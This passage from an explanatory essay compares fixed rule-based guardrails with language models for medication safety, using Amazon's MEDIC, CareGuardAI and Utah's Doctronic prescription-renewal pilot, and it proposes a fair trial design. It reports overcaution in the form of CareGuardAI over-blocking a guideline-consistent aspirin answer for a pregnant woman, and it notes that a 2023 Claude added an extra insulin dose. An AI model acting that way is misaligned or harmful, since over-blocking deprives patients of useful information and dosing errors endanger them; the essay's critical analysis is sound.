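| A part has more than one value | "One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb, and the drug needs one | "One tablet by mouth daily" |
| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose for a tablet or capsule | "Take by mouth daily" |

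These rules test whether a direction is complete and consistent, not whether the treatment is safe. A Bactrim direction that reads "Take one tablet by mouth twice daily" would pass all five rules even if the patient also takes warfarin, so the pharmacist still has to check for interactions.

### Where MEDIC's advantage came from

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with T5, an older language model they had trained on 1.5 million directions. T5 wrote whole directions and had no guardrails. Reviewers read both systems' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them.

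T5 made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC gave a suggestion, T5 made only 0.58 times as many (0.33 to 0.92). Amazon kept the actual counts confidential, but the ratios are enough to show where the errors were. If MEDIC made 100 errors, the numbers would be about:

| Prescriptions | MEDIC | T5 |
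|---|---|---|
| The 80% that MEDIC answered | 100 | 58 |
| The 20% that MEDIC withheld | 0 | 93 |
| All | 100 | 151 |

T5 produced better text, but MEDIC did better overall only because it produced no output on the cases where T5 made most of its errors. T5 could not have identified those cases by itself because its confidence scores were misleadingly high.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much the guardrails would help T5. If T5's output had been withheld wherever MEDIC's was, its errors would have fallen from 151 to 58, or by 62%. Withholding a random fifth of the outputs would have removed only about 20% of the errors. The guardrails were therefore good at finding difficult cases, although the wide confidence intervals make the 62% uncertain. Pais and colleagues did not build a system that combined T5 with the guardrails, which would also need MEDIC's extraction step.

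The zero in the table also overstates MEDIC's advantage, because technicians have to write the withheld directions themselves and sometimes make mistakes. MEDIC would keep its overall advantage only if technicians made fewer than 51 errors on those prescriptions, about 55% of T5's number. The comparison counted neither technicians' errors nor the wrong suggestions they would have noticed and corrected.

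MEDIC's advantage may also matter little for patients. Pharmacists judged few of either system's errors to be clinically severe, and the systems did not differ significantly in severe errors or in dose and frequency errors.

A 2023 version of Claude, which had seen at most ten examples of the task, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC. One of Claude's errors added an extra bedtime dose of insulin. Current models would probably do much better, so this ratio is of little use today.

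### The 33% fall in live use

After Amazon started using MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison with an older system that already combined rules and machine learning, so it doesn't show what rules add to a model that has none.

Better suggestions are the most likely reason for the fall, and both the extraction model and the rules could have contributed. Technicians adopted MEDIC's suggestions 28.5% more often than the old system's and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they adopted. Withholding more cases can't explain the fall, because MEDIC offered suggestions 18.3% more often than the old system did.

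A fall in near misses is also weaker evidence than a fall in harm, because a near miss is an error that someone caught. If pharmacists check less carefully once the directions look cleaner, near misses can fall while more errors reach patients. In this invented example, near misses fall by a third and the number of errors that reach patients doubles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in directions sent to pharmacists | 100 | 80 |
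| Share that pharmacists catch | 90% | 75% |
| Near misses | 90 | 60 |
| Errors that reach patients | 10 | 20 |

There is no sign that this happened at Amazon, but only an independent check of the directions that pharmacists approved could rule it out.

MEDIC also compares what the technician typed with what the doctor wrote, and flags differences. In a test on past near misses, it flagged 95.1%. This sensitivity figure doesn't show how many correct directions the system would also flag. Pais and colleagues report that performance in live use differed from the test, which they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

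### A language model without a rule-based rival

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) set out to evaluate language models as an alternative to rule-based alerts. In this Singapore study, six pharmacists reviewed 40 invented patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors. They found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Results did not differ to a statistically significant degree between pharmacists alone, pharmacists with the model and the model alone.

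Pharmacists did worse with the model on one kind of problem, unsuitable dosing, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had not been limited to carefully selected, current dosing guidelines. A fixed dose table might help if someone keeps it current and the software has the patient's kidney function and other relevant facts. Giving the model reference material did not improve its accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%.

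No group in the study used rule-based alerts. Ong and colleagues explain that alert systems vary too much between hospitals to standardize, and that some pharmacists would have known them better than others. Both are real difficulties, but the study can't show whether a model should replace rules or work alongside them.

### When a model scores the risk

Unlike MEDIC, *CareGuardAI* relies on models for most of its safety judgements. The limit for releasing an answer is fixed at a score of 2, but a language model assigns the score.

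The system also has a fixed component that runs before the reply is written. A small model sorts the patient's question into one of six risk categories and can generate follow-up questions about facts such as pregnancy. Hand-written rules then turn the category and the patient's answers into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for GPT-4o-mini, which writes the reply.

This part of the study compares one model with and without added instructions. On 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, 19.7% of replies contained a safety violation without the instructions and 2.8% with them. But the instructions forbid much of what counts as a violation on the test, including diagnosing and prescribing, so a model that follows them will score well even if its answers are less useful.

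In one example, a woman six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her healthcare provider, said that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), and warned that higher doses are usually unsuitable. The paper classes this reply as high-risk. The approved replacement says only that aspirin is sometimes used, that it can pose risks, and that she should ask her midwife or obstetrician. The replacement looks more like over-blocking than a safety improvement, because the original reply agrees with the guidelines the paper cites and gives her more to discuss at her appointment.

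Between 98.7% and 99.8% of answers met both limits, compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. These scores came from the system's own evaluators. When the team tested the evaluator for made-up claims on answers known to be true or false, it had an AUROC of 77%. Given one true and one false answer, it would rate the false one as riskier about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. That is not accurate enough to establish that almost every released answer is reliable.

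The paper acknowledges that the system may be too cautious and send people with minor questions to a doctor unnecessarily. Fixed rules can be just as cautious. But anyone can read a rule against naming aspirin and object to it, whereas it is harder to find out why a model gave an answer a score of 4.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, under a temporary waiver of state rules. The patient proves their identity and photographs a label or pill bottle. The system compares the photograph with dispensing records from Surescripts, a US prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

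The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets fixed limits on what the system may do:

- A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug.
- The drug must be on a list of 192, which excludes controlled substances.
- A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days and can't change the treatment.
- Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician.
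- A physician takes over if the dispensing records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

A list of permitted drugs is safer than a list of dangerous ones in one respect, because the system can't renew a drug that nobody has considered. Utah's list includes neither warfarin nor trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the two drugs in the warfarin example, so the system can't renew either.

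Drugs on the list still need to be checked for interactions. They include ibuprofen and naproxen, which can cause bleeding in someone whose usual doctor prescribes warfarin. To catch this, the system has to find warfarin in the dispensing records or learn about it from the patient. The agreement requires an interaction check but leaves open whether fixed rules or a model should perform it.

Missing patient facts are a larger problem. The same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that dispensing records lack information such as kidney tests, blood pressure and recent diagnoses, and concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the program treats. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment. It argued that many doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions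 without full records, and that a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

The office argued in part that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it proposed recent blood tests for patients taking any of four drugs on the list: chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.

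For the three clotting drugs, it proposed a check that is close to a deterministic guardrail. The system would ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, a physician would take over. The check is easy to test and doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but a patient who doesn't know that their cold remedy contains ibuprofen may answer no to the painkiller question.

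### Physician review and the licensing board's objection

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are too small to detect rare dangers. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, reviewers would see an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. Even if they found no dangerous renewal among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. That would give much better coverage, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients.

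Later sampling would miss most rare errors too. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and physicians who reviewed a tenth of all the renewals would expect to see one.

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this review a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

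The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers concerns about the first phase well, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five people overseeing the program was a doctor.

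Outside opinion is also divided. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the safeguards as meaningful, while the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June expressing concern and asking it to press for strong protections.

### What the Utah results show

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second review.

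The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians initially disagreed with 9% of those recommendations, or about 6.5% of all cases. Some of these disagreements may have been about good practice rather than danger. But the sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. They also checked the system's decisions without first making their own, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has begun an independent review.

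Yesil argues that agreement with physicians measures whether the system follows the protocol, not whether it prevents harm. A physician who reads the same incomplete record can agree with a bad renewal. Measuring harm would require following patients after they got the drug and comparing them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

The 28% is just as hard to interpret, because a referral to a physician is a good result for a patient with a new kidney problem but over-blocking for one who could safely have had the renewal. Medical Economics reports that patients whose requests the system doesn't clear can get a free video visit, which makes an unnecessary referral less harmful, though it still takes up the patient's and the physician's time.

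The results also can't show how much the fixed limits contributed, because every case involved the limits, the model and a physician. Utah has since approved three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A first prescription lacks one of the refill program's main protections, that a clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient.

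Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The policy office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the limit. Such terms affect safety as well as fairness, because a company that pays little for a harmful renewal has less reason to maintain a check that turns customers away.

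### The case against filtering finished answers

Critics of filters that run after the model complain mainly that the filters let dangerous answers through and give people too much to review. *CareGuardAI* makes a version of the first complaint, that fixed guardrails adapt poorly to context. For example, a sentence about aspirin may be harmless in a general explanation but dangerous as advice to a particular patient. Ong and colleagues make the second complaint, blaming rule-based systems for alert fatigue.

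Even with guardrails, MEDIC made about 1.7 times as many errors on the prescriptions it answered as T5 did without them. It also left about a fifth of prescriptions for technicians to write. This burden can be much heavier in open conversation, where the review policy diverted most of the harmless mental-health prompts.

Another option is to give the model the facts before it writes. In late 2023, Pais and colleagues added details from the drug catalog to the prompts of ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude. All three wrote better directions but still struggled with the most complex examples. Newer models would probably use the facts better, but a developer would still have to check the answer to know whether the model had used a fact correctly.

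The best reply to the complaint about reviewers is that a good rule selects a small group of cases with a high error rate for them to check. Suppose T5 makes 30 errors per 1,000 prescriptions. If the ratios from Amazon's test held, the 200 prescriptions that MEDIC withholds would contain about 18 of those errors, or one in 11. The other 800 would contain about 12, or one in 70. People who handle only the withheld cases would therefore deal with most of the errors while checking a fifth of the prescriptions.

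Rules can also apply before the text is finished. Utah's drug list limits what the system can do, whatever the model writes. In *CareGuardAI*, no more than 1.1% of the test questions needed a rewrite after the model had received its instructions, so the final filter was rarely needed.

The critics' argument is much stronger for open-ended advice than for pharmacy labels. A label has a few parts, and the catalog lists the permitted values for many of them, so software can detect a contradiction. A chatbot's answer, however, can be dangerous because of something the patient never mentioned. Rules will probably help more if developers first limit what the model may do, for example by having it choose from approved answers about warfarin instead of writing its own.

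### A fair test

None of these studies ran the same model with and without fixed rules and then followed what happened to people. Lyu and colleagues came close by using one model both to supply facts to rules and to judge conversations directly, but they compared the verdicts and did not measure harm. The evidence from finance, law and public benefits seems thinner still, with no published trial measuring whether such rules protect the people who receive the advice.

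A fair test would need at least three groups, all using the same model:

- **Model alone.** Users get every answer as the model wrote it.
- **Model with rules.** The software blocks, changes or flags answers according to the rules.
- **Model with random withholding.** The software withholds the same share of answers as the rules do, but chooses them at random.

The random group shows whether the rules pick out dangerous answers or just reduce the number of answers, as in the estimate for T5.

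Before involving any users, the team could generate one answer to each question and run it through all three procedures. This removes the differences that arise when a model answers the same question twice. Someone who didn't write the rules should write the test questions and include dangers that no rule covers. Reviewers should judge the answers without knowing which procedure each one went through, and count the dangerous advice that remains and the useful advice that the rules removed.

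The trial with real users then has to follow everyone, including those who got no answer. In this invented example with 1,000 questions per group, the rules withhold 200 answers and reduce harm from the rest by 60%:

| | Model alone | Rules, and a pharmacist answers the withheld questions | Rules, and nobody answers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed by an answer from the model | 30 | 12 | 12 |
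| People harmed after the model's answer was withheld | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Total harmed | 30 | 14 | 32 |

One set of rules roughly halves the harm and the other slightly increases it. This difference appears only when researchers follow the withheld cases, so a study of released answers alone would report the same success for both.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the earlier example, users followed 140 dangerous answers out of 10,000 without a check and 113 with one, if they stayed equally alert. A trial would need about 27,000 people in each group, with one answer per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one in ten of the dangerous answers people followed caused an injury, the trial would need about 270,000 people per group to detect the difference in injuries. Only a large chatbot company or a health system could run a trial of that size.

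Utah could run a smaller version now, while physicians still review every renewal. The system could process each request twice, once with the fixed limits and once without, and hide both results until the physician has decided. Comparing the three decisions would show which dangerous renewals the limits stopped and which safe ones they blocked, without exposing any patient to an unchecked decision. The state could contact the patients a few months later, including those who never got their refill.
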